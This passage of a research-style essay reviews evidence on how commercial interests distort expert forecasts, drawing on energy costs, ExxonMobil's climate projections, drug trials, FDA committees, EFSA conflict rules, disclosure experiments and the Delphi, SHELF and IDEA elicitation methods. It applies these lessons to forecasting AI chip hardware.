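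Almost all the forecasts, from models and experts alike, underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments and markets began to favour clean technology. If so, the six technologies don't provide six independent tests. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers similarly warn that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. The longest forecasts also ran only ten years.

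Trend models can be wrong too. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) describes them as the best statistical methods found so far for average global costs, which makes them a sensible baseline. But in 2015 they would have underestimated how fast onshore wind costs were about to fall. Until then, those costs had fallen by 10% to 20% each time the world's total wind capacity doubled. Over the next five years, they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling.

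Some of the causes were outside the scope of the forecasts. Experts in the wind survey were told to ignore changes in interest rates and commodity prices, both of which then fell. Wiser and colleagues estimate that these falls explain only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Governments also began to auction contracts to the lowest bidder, and turbines grew faster than expected. By 2019, less than a third of the way from 2014 to 2030, average turbine sizes had already grown nearly half as much as experts had predicted for the whole period.

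Concern for reputation may have contributed to pessimistic forecasts. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much in a decade. Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled this pull towards the consensus, which would affect academics at least as much as company staff. It may persist, since *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published forecasts are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

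Researchers may also have been asking experts the wrong question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, then estimate future costs from the record of similar technologies. When they tried this on onshore wind, solar panels and a second kind of solar power, their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. They made these projections after the costs were known, which is easier than forecasting. The method might also reduce commercial bias, because an engineer rating a part's complexity can't easily tell which answer would help the employer, but that is only a guess.

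### A correction that works by accident

Suppose a forecaster reads the nuclear study, decides that industry experts overestimate costs by 32%, and divides all their forecasts by 1.32, which lowers each one by about 24%.

For onshore wind in 2015, this correction would have worked well. Developers expected costs to fall 10% by 2020, from 100 to 90. The correction lowers 90 to 68, and the implied fall of 32% is in the middle of the observed range. But the researchers, who had forecast a fall of 9%, needed almost the same correction. The forecaster would have mistaken a general error for a commercial one, and so left the researchers' forecasts uncorrected.

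The same correction would make the old forecasts of US nuclear costs less accurate. Those forecasts were already about a third of the actual cost, and lowering them by 24% would reduce them to about a quarter.

Wind turbines and solar panels are mass-produced, while each nuclear plant is a large construction project. Meng and colleagues found a similar divide in their own forecasts for 2030, where the models predicted lower costs than experts did for technologies made in small repeated units and higher costs for the rest. By analogy, experts of every affiliation might be too pessimistic about the price of chips and too optimistic about the cost of the factories and data centres that make and house them. Hardware data would have to confirm this, but the analogy suggests that what experts are asked about could matter more than what kind of employer they have.

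### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

These surveys don't show whether a company's experts believe what the company says in public, because they record only what experts told researchers. The best evidence on that question from the energy industry concerns climate change.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. They found 16 projections of global temperature in documents dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers. The study classed between 63% and 83% of the projections as accurate, meaning that any difference from the observed warming was within the statistical uncertainty.

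On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, which matched projections by independent academics and governments within the uncertainty. The company's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. They reached these results even though their employer, an oil company, stood to lose a great deal if people acted on them.

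In public, however, the company exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models and professed not to know when warming would be measurable, according to Supran and colleagues. In the terms used for hardware experts, the scientists' work shows little sign of belief distortion, while the company's statements look like reporting distortion on a large scale.

ExxonMobil says its critics' accusations are false. In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, a press release from Rahmstorf's research institute, PIK, Supran calls the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence. In the company's favour, five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, so it had not kept all its climate science secret. That doesn't explain why its public statements contradicted the papers.

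Supran and Oreskes also have a stake in the argument. They disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. This matters more for their choice of which public statements to present alongside the accuracy figures than for the figures themselves, which anyone can check by comparing the company's graphs with temperature records.

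The study compares what Exxon's scientists concluded with what the company said publicly. Different people may have been responsible for each, so it doesn't show that any individual believed one thing and said another. That is mildly encouraging for a forecaster, because it means a chip company's misleading press release is weak evidence that its engineers would mislead a researcher who asked them privately. But Exxon's scientists worked with outsiders and published in journals, where other experts could catch their mistakes. When an engineer forecasts the yield of an unreleased chip, only colleagues at the same company can check the answer.

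## What does pharmaceutical forecasting show about commercial interest?

Forecasts about drugs are easier to check than forecasts about unreleased chips, because drug sales and many trial results become public. Medical researchers have also spent decades recording which experts take money from which companies. The evidence covers three kinds of judgement. A sales forecast estimates what a drug will earn. A success probability is the chance that a clinical trial will favour the drug or that the drug will reach the market. An opinion on whether a drug works interprets existing evidence, so it isn't strictly a forecast, but researchers have studied commercial bias most in opinions of this kind.

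### How much will the drug earn?

In *Pharmaceutical forecasting: throwing darts?* (2013), Cha, Rifai and Sarraf of the consultancy McKinsey compared 1,700 stock analysts' forecasts with the sales of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. More than 60% of the consensus forecasts, which combine several analysts' figures, missed the drug's actual peak sales by over 40%. Fierce Pharma reports that forecasts were off by 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch, and still 45% six years after launch, when analysts had years of sales data.

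Before launch, analysts tended to underestimate sales of large companies' drugs and overestimate sales of small companies' drugs. Commercial interest could explain the optimism about small companies, which often fund research by selling shares through banks that also employ analysts. But a small company may also lack the sales force to reach all the patients the analysts counted. Analysts were also more likely to underestimate sales of cancer drugs, perhaps because those drugs later won approval for more kinds of patient. They were more likely to overestimate sales of drugs for the heart and nervous system.

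A commenter on *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*, an online post about the study, objected that the forecasters were Wall Street analysts, not industry experts. The commenter called the result another sign "that advertisers lie" and asked to see companies' internal projections instead. The study indeed can't show what drug companies' own staff expected. But the post also quotes the finding that the median forecast was within 4% of actual sales. If the analysts had mainly been advertising, most of their forecasts should have been too high, but about half were too low.

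The median may understate how optimistic the forecasters were, though. A forecast can't be more than 100% too low, while a significant number were over 160% too high, so the average error was probably more optimistic than the median. The study also covers only drugs that reached the market, so it leaves out forecasts of billions in sales for drugs that regulators then rejected.

Forecasters at drug companies commonly start from the number of people who have a disease. Suppose a million people have it, doctors diagnose half of them and treat 60% of those, a fifth of the treated patients get the new drug, and a year's supply costs $10,000. Annual sales would be $600 million. A project team that raises each of the first four figures by a tenth gets $878 million, even though no single change would look unreasonable.

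*Addressing Bias in Pharmaceutical Pipeline Forecasting* (Murgatroyd, 2025) discusses why people might manipulate these forecasts and proposes governance checks against it. The article treats manipulation as a potential problem, so it is better evidence that forecasters worry about manipulation than of how much it changes the forecasts. Because each forecast is calculated from separate inputs, someone outside the project could set each input from the record of earlier drugs before the team sees the total. The same check would suit forecasts of chip demand, which are often calculated by multiplying the number of data centres by chips per data centre and price per chip.

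### Will the trial succeed?

Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University asks medical experts for probabilities and then waits for the results. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 740 people in charge of newly registered trials answered questions about their own trials. The table covers the trials that had an outcome by the time of the analysis.

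| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment does significantly better on the trial's main measure | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on the main result and much worse on recruitment and timing. Forecasting the historical rate of on-time completion, 27%, for every trial would have scored 0.14 on timing.

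The investigators did know something about their treatments. In pairs of one successful and one failed trial, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about three-quarters of the time. On the same measure, forecasts of whether a trial would finish on time scored 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from chance.

This limits what a correction for optimism could achieve. Subtracting the average excess from every forecast reduces the average squared error by the square of that excess. For forecasts of the main result, the error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than always saying 50%. For forecasts of timing, it would fall from 0.52 to about 0.17, still worse than using the historical rate.

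Drug-company money can't explain much of the optimism, because companies were the sole sponsors of only 15 of the 104 trials in the first row. Most of the investigators were presumably hoping for a publication or a better treatment for their patients. They earned nothing for accurate forecasts, and Benjamin and colleagues note that some may have projected confidence despite private doubts. Only 17% of those invited took part, so the investigators who replied may have been unusual.

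Comparing investigators with outsiders would show whether running a trial makes people more optimistic about it. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020) asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the results of three trials. Co-investigators and independent experts were about equally accurate, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the study did not find the co-investigators more optimistic about the treatments. Only 18% of the experts beat an uninformative forecast. Three trials are too few to rule out a difference, but this is one of the few studies in which people with and without a stake forecast the same events.

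Cancer specialists did better in Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. The 148 specialists forecast 25 trials with an average squared error of about 0.22. They told successes from failures about as well as Benjamin's investigators did, but their probabilities matched the actual frequencies much more closely. That would make sense if people who run a trial know about as much as other specialists but are more hopeful. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different diseases and trials.

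Doussau and colleagues designed their study to test whether practice improves forecasts. They randomly chose some of the specialists to first predict the results of five finished trials and see how accurate they had been. The training made almost no difference (0.21 against 0.22), perhaps because the specialists had little optimism to correct. It might help more when people forecast their own projects.

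People who aren't selling anything are also optimistic about recruitment. In *Estimating Site Performance (ESP)*, trial managers predicted that 43 of 56 trial sites would meet their recruitment targets, and 34 of the 56 did. The managers were right about 35 sites, one more than if they had predicted that every site would meet its target. So when a chip company's staff name a launch date that proves too early, part of the error is probably ordinary optimism about their own plans.

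### Why do companies continue weak projects?

A drug normally passes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, and the larger Phases II and III test whether the drug works. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established firms to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs advanced beyond Phase II. The pattern was stronger among small firms with a lot of cash.

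Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it, at their shareholders' expense. Managers of established firms have other drugs to work on and drop weak ones more readily. The result for cash-rich firms fits this conclusion, since a manager can continue a hopeless project only while the money lasts. But the managers may have sincerely believed in their drugs. Investing more money in a project shows that somebody wanted it to continue, but not how likely they thought it was to succeed.

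The hardware counterpart is a start-up with one new kind of chip. If the chip never works, the start-up's engineers lose their jobs, while an Nvidia engineer whose project fails can probably move to another. Most surveys would give both engineers the same affiliation. One extra question, about how many other products the employer has, might predict optimism better than asking whether the employer sells chips.

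### GSK asks its own experts

The British drug company GSK has tried to get realistic probabilities from people who want their projects to go ahead. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 GSK sessions in 2015 and 2016. In each session, experts used a structured procedure called SHELF to estimate how well a drug worked before it went into a trial.

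Companies usually design late trials to have a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as assumed. The sessions help to avoid the common mistake of treating that figure as the trial's overall chance of success. In *Use of Informative Priors in Model-Informed Drug Development*, Best gives an example of a trial designed for a drug with an effect of 2 points.

| True effect of the drug (points) | Experts' probability | Chance that the trial succeeds if so | Product |
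|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 35% | 36% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 99.9% | 1% |

The products add up to 54%, so the trial is only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. A chip schedule can mislead in the same way if its shipping date assumes that every step will work.

Dallow and colleagues found that, without careful guidance, experts could describe the effect they wanted to see instead of the one they expected. At GSK, the person running the session challenges experts when they do this. The company also records conflicts of interest, tries to include some experts from outside the project, and can show everyone how often similar drugs have succeeded. Dallow and colleagues concede that there is no ideal balance between expertise and impartiality.

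In one session, six experts assessed a two-drug combination for rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. Their shared estimate implied a 55% chance of success in the next trial, while a statistical model gave about 80%. The development team then favoured running its two large trials one after the other instead of at the same time, which would limit the loss if the first failed. Dallow and colleagues call the model over-optimistic, but they don't report the trials' results.

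Another of GSK's sessions shows how easily a forecaster could mistake a difference in assumptions for commercial bias. In a discussion of a trial for a rare disease with occasional flare-ups, one expert predicted many more flares among placebo patients than the other experts did, assuming that doctors wouldn't enrol people whose disease was stable. Best reports that the planned trial had a 78% chance of success on this expert's assumption and 43% on the group's. If that expert had been the only one from industry, the 35-point gap would have looked like commercial bias.

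Best's slides count more than 60 sessions, but GSK had not yet shown that the sessions made its forecasts more accurate. Dallow and colleagues say this would require comparing many estimates with the results of finished trials. GSK also has an advantage over anyone surveying chip engineers, because it loses money if its experts persuade it to run a bad trial, whereas a chip company loses nothing if an AI forecaster publishes the wrong date.

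### Does the drug work?

Studies paid for by a drug's maker tend to favour the drug. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, and sponsored studies were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment.

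Drug companies can reasonably reply that they pay to test the drugs most likely to work, which could explain why sponsored studies get better results. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (0.83 times as often). The choice of drugs doesn't easily explain this, because picking a good drug should improve the results and the conclusion together.

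Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested the companies' reply by finding psychiatric drugs that had been compared with the same alternatives in trials with different funders. The maker of the antidepressant Effexor, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs, as they claim, and that they compare them with weaker ones. Neither practice can explain the 49%, because that figure comes from comparing trials of the same drug against the same competitors.

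Most of the effect arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. The average of the published results could therefore be biased even if each result was honest, just as an average of chip forecasts is biased when engineers with bad news decline to answer. Chip makers can also run many performance tests and publish only the flattering results, with no register of how many tests they ran.

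Drug trial results are associated with researchers' own financial ties as well as with the sponsor's interests. Ahn, Keyhani and their colleagues studied the lead investigators of drug trials. According to counts from their study reported in Applied Clinical Trials, 78% of trials had positive results when the investigator had financial ties to the drug's maker, compared with 52% when the investigator had none. The association held after the researchers accounted for who funded the trial. It doesn't show that the money changed the results, because companies may prefer to hire investigators with a record of successful trials.

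### Do experts with several clients show less bias?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members whose only financial tie was to the drug's sponsor as for members without ties. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant. If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, then by these ratios a member tied only to the sponsor has a 69% chance and a member tied to both sides has a 64% chance.

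The kind of tie seemed to matter more. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds of supporting the sponsor, which would raise a 60% chance to 88%. The reported p-value implies a wide margin of error, from roughly 1.6 to 15 times the odds. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both sides had lower odds of supporting the sponsor than members with no ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). With so many kinds of tie to compare, this result could easily be due to chance.

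The votes are weak evidence that a consultant who works for Nvidia, AMD and Google will be nearly impartial. Going by the p-values, the true ratio for members with ties to both sides could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so it could be as large as the ratio for members tied only to the sponsor. The consultant's clients may also share an interest. Nvidia and AMD are rivals, but both gain if people expect demand for AI chips to grow quickly.

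Votes also don't show who was right, since the members without ties may have been too strict. Someone on a company's advisory board may have joined because they already thought well of its drugs, or may know more about them.

Other researchers have found that conflicts of interest hardly affect what the committees decide. Pink Sheet reports that Peter Lurie and colleagues at the campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some kinds of conflict and votes. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that reached a similar conclusion.

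These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's because few people at the meetings had a conflict, about 13% at the median. If each of them is nine points more likely to support the sponsor, the expected share of favourable votes rises by about one point, which will rarely change a decision. On a hardware panel with 80% of its members from chip companies, the same nine-point shift in those members would move the average by about seven points.

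### Clear results and compulsory disclosure

Benjamin and colleagues could score their investigators' forecasts because each trial had publicly registered its planned size and completion date before it started, and most trials had a main measure that either showed a significant benefit or didn't. Few hardware questions are that clear. For example, there are competing definitions of a working Chinese lithography machine. A forecaster can make a question clearer by specifying the quantity, threshold, deadline and data source in advance. This works well for price-performance or shipments, but less well for a technology nobody has built yet.

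Drug forecasters also have far more past cases to learn from than chip forecasters do. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated success rates by disease and phase from trials of more than 21,000 compounds. An expert who gives a new cancer drug a 70% chance has to explain why it should beat the historical rate for cancer drugs. Chip manufacturing has gone through only a few dozen generations, each different from the last, so historical rates are a much weaker check on an engineer's optimism about the next one.

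Pham-Kanter's study depended on compulsory disclosure. The FDA requires its expert committee members to disclose financial conflicts, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* explains. A US government database also lists companies' payments to doctors. Nobody keeps a similar list of which chip engineers own Nvidia shares or which professors consult for Intel, so a forecaster has to ask them and can't easily check the answers.

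Even in medicine, the rules miss many financial ties. Many speakers at one FDA hearing supported a drug after accepting money from its maker, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, for expenses such as travel. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has given less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund.

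Drug companies can also pay advisers after the vote. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count of 107 physicians who advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 of whom received payments from drug companies. A disclosure form completed before the meeting can't list later payments. Similarly, a university chip researcher who hopes to work for Nvidia could truthfully report no ties to the company and still have a good reason not to annoy it.

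## How should the panel be chosen and the questions asked?

A forecaster can do much of the correcting for commercial interest before any expert gives a number, by deciding whom to ask, what they must declare, how they will work together and exactly what the questions are. The forecaster doesn't need to know how biased anyone is to make these decisions.

### Exclude, balance or only question?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on the safety of products such as pesticides and food additives. Its *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) bars people from its scientific panels while they work for, or own shares in, a company with a stake in EFSA's opinions. Experts are also excluded if they hold a consulting, management or advisory role for a private body on the panel's subject, or held one in the past two years. The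 same applies if private money makes up more than 25% of their relevant research funding. Employees of campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations can't take part either, according to a factsheet from EFSA (2024).

EFSA's director can make an exception for a working group if nobody else has essential expertise, but never for a current industry employee or shareholder. According to a count cited by EPHA, a European public health alliance, EFSA barred 85 experts under an earlier version of the policy. EPHA welcomed this, but the number of exclusions doesn't show whether EFSA's opinions became more accurate.

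On a hardware panel, these rules would remove everyone at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and with them most of the knowledge of unreleased products. The two-year wait would also make former employees' inside knowledge out of date. At 49% growth a year, price-performance more than doubles in two years, so the chips they knew about would no longer be the best on sale.

Some interests would remain. EFSA generally treats teaching and research at public institutions as free of conflict, so a professor seeking a grant for nanotube transistors could join the panel but could not assess their own published results. *The Health Equity and Effectiveness of Policy Options to Reduce Dietary Salt*, an English policy forecast, relied on experts who all had an academic interest in getting people to eat less salt. The researchers concede that a different group would probably have given different judgements.

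Excluding experts with commercial interests is partly a way to maintain trust in the forecast. EFSA's definition of a conflict includes any interest that people could reasonably think compromises an expert's independence, whether or not it does. Exclusion may be needed for a forecast that will be quoted in a dispute over export controls, but it is less useful when the only goal is accuracy.

The alternative is to invite people whose interests oppose each other. Suppose sellers' forecasts run eight points too high on average and buyers' run four points too low. A panel with equal numbers of each would still be two points too high. Two buyers for every seller would cancel the bias, but the organizers would have to know both biases to choose that ratio. A seller and a buyer can also both gain from high expectations of AI demand, as rival chip makers can. Balancing the panel also doesn't correct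 an error that everyone shares, like the pessimism about wind power.

The panel should mix commercial interests, mainly because rivals notice what the others leave out. A Google engineer probably knows which of Nvidia's performance tests are flattering. A former Nvidia employee can explain how often internal schedules slip, although they may still own shares or be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The panel also needs people from neighbouring fields. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasting, cites an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys in which the experts who considered themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower.

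When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) won't allow someone on a panel, it can still invite them as a "hearing expert". Hearing experts present information and answer questions, but can't vote, draft the opinion or join the panel's discussion of it. They must submit a declaration of interests, which EFSA publishes but doesn't screen.

This could work well for hardware. In the earlier invented example, four outsiders typically missed by 7.5 points and ten biased insiders by 5.3. Suppose that questioning the insiders reduces the outsiders' scatter from 15 points to 8 but gives them 2 points of bias. The outsiders' typical miss would then fall to 4.5 points, which is lower than either earlier figure.

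Whether the insiders mention a forecast partly determines how much bias they pass on. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as what the population of the United States is. Each student first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

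Panellists should write down a first estimate before they hear from an insider, and the insider should give them measurements rather than forecasts. An ASML engineer can report how many wafers an hour a machine processed last month without predicting when China will match it. The engineer can still choose which measurements to mention, so it helps to put the same written questions to a customer or rival. The forecaster can also record the insiders' own forecasts privately, leaving them out of the average, to check later whether they were better than the panel's.

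### What should experts declare?

Experts for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) declare their current interests and those of the past five years. They list jobs, shares, management and advisory posts, consultancy, research funding, patents and memberships, both their own and those of a spouse and any financially dependent parents or children. They also provide the information needed to work out how much each interest contributed to their income. An advisory post that brings in over 5% of annual earnings counts as consultancy, and one that brings in over 25% counts as employment. EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and can ask to see tax records. It can ban an expert for up to ten years for hiding a conflict.

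A forecaster has no such powers, but can borrow the form. For hardware experts it should also ask about:

- stock options and shares they have yet to receive, as a rough multiple of annual salary
- whether the employer sells, buys or rents out the chips in question, and how many other products it has
- any subsidy application or lobbying campaign that the forecast could affect
- jobs they are applying for
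- whether anyone at the employer will see or approve their answers

Experts will be more willing to answer if the organiser keeps their names out of the results. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of health spending, kept responses anonymous but recorded which organisations its policy experts belonged to, so the researchers could still compare groups.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, and that listeners don't discount the advice enough.

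In the dissertation's first experiment, 147 students worked as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each, while the estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned money for guessing accurately. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. When the estimators didn't know this, those advisers' suggestions averaged $3.32 above their own private estimates. When a note under the suggestion disclosed it, the gap was $7.10, and the estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

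Cain acknowledges a flaw in this experiment. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Only the advisers saw the prices of comparable homes.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
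|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $200,529 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's answer | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure raised the biased advisers' suggestions by about $19,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than they did without disclosure, which was too little to offset the increase. Their answers rose, though possibly by chance, and their earnings fell by a statistically significant amount. The advisers' private estimates hardly changed, so disclosure mostly affected what they reported rather than what they believed. Cain suggests that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

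The house-price experiment appeared in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' answers in Sah's experiment, but when she combined the data from both experiments, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

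Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest could either reduce or increase advisers' bias, depending on whether people in that setting thought advisers should put clients or themselves first. An engineer invited as a scientist may therefore give a less biased answer than one invited as a company's representative.

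Listeners can't be relied on to correct for an expert's commercial interest themselves, even when they are told about it. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues found that patients who received letters about their doctors' financial ties learned about the ties but did not trust the doctors significantly less. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure could make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser.

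These results are a poor reason to stop asking about interests. Unlike engineers answering an anonymous survey, the advisers in the house experiment had to write the disclosure by hand directly under their suggestion, and their pay depended on one listener's reaction. Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with such advice often enough to know how much to discount it, and a forecaster with records of past answers could become one of them. To limit the side effects, the forecaster could ask experts for their employers at recruitment and for financial details only after they submit their forecasts. Experts should know from the start that the financial questions are coming, but they won't have just disclosed a conflict when they choose a number.

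### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are procedures for combining several experts' judgements without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result.

In a Delphi exercise, each expert first answers a questionnaire privately. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their forecasts. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually reports the median.

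Anonymity helps against employer pressure. A TSMC engineer can forecast a delay without publicly contradicting the company's schedule, provided the written reasons don't reveal who wrote them. But anonymity won't change the answer of an engineer who believes the schedule. It may even help someone who wants to mislead, because colleagues won't know who made the exaggerated forecast.

The summary can correct an information error if it includes reasons, such as evidence that customers have placed duplicate orders. If it contains only numbers, experts may move towards the middle. When eight of ten panellists work for chip makers, the middle is the chip makers' view, and the two outsiders may abandon a better forecast.

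SHELF, the procedure GSK used for drug trials, relies more on discussion. The experts start with a shared file of evidence. Each privately gives a plausible range and judges how likely different parts of it are. One way to do this is the "roulette" method. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, experts used it to distribute 20 chips over possible numbers of cases, with each chip standing for a 5% chance. The experts then compare and defend their answers, and a facilitator helps them agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

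Asking experts what an impartial observer would think may not correct for commercial interest. Spamann's law students stayed just as biased when reminded to answer as neutral observers. SHELF also includes other people who can object, which the students didn't have. But everyone on the panel knows who is speaking, so an engineer may hesitate to describe a manufacturing problem in front of a customer.

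IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts investigate the question and answer privately, discuss the anonymous answers, then estimate again in private. The organiser averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. IDEA suits a hardware panel better than SHELF, because an engineer who learns something in the discussion can change their forecast without announcing it.

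Under IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The organiser then stretches or shrinks the ranges to make them comparable. Suppose an expert's range for annual growth is 20% to 50%, with a best estimate of 35% and 60% confidence. To turn it into an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives 15% to 55%.

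| Step | Where it is used | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared file of evidence | SHELF, often IDEA | Errors from seeing only one firm's data | Selective reading of the file |
| Private first answer | All three | Deference to a boss or customer | Sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration |
| Anonymous feedback with reasons | Delphi, IDEA | Information errors, fear of standing out | Errors that most of the panel share |
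| Open discussion | SHELF, IDEA | Belief distortion, if outsiders challenge it | Facts that nobody is allowed to disclose |
| Private second answer | Delphi, IDEA | Pressure to agree in public | An interest in the result |
| Agreed distribution | SHELF | Careless or unexplained extremes | Employer pressure, a persuasive exaggerator |
| Median or average | Delphi, IDEA | Random error | Bias common to the panel |

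Using the median forecast instead of the average limits the effect of one expert who exaggerates. If five experts forecast growth of 25%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 90%, the average is 41% and the median is 30%. The median no longer offers this protection if three of the five exaggerate.

Research cited in *Past speculations of the future* suggests that several rounds can make forecasts more accurate, but agreement by itself is weak evidence of accuracy. The salt researchers skipped discussion to preserve the full range of their experts' uncertainty. But discussion doesn't always narrow that range. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of New Zealand bays, experts gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it.

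None of these procedures supplies knowledge that the whole panel lacks. In 2021, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed a hybrid approach in which technical experts take turns with people who understand how technologies are adopted and regulated, and each group's judgements inform the other's next round. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

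That fits what went wrong with the wind forecasts, which missed the effect of governments auctioning contracts. For chips, the technical experts could estimate what a factory can produce, and then specialists in export controls, electricity supply and finance could explain what might prevent it from being built or its output from being sold. But wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and the pilot didn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. The briefings also might not move a biased median. A specialist in export controls may have a commercial interest too, for example by working for a law firm with chip makers as clients.

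### Asking better questions

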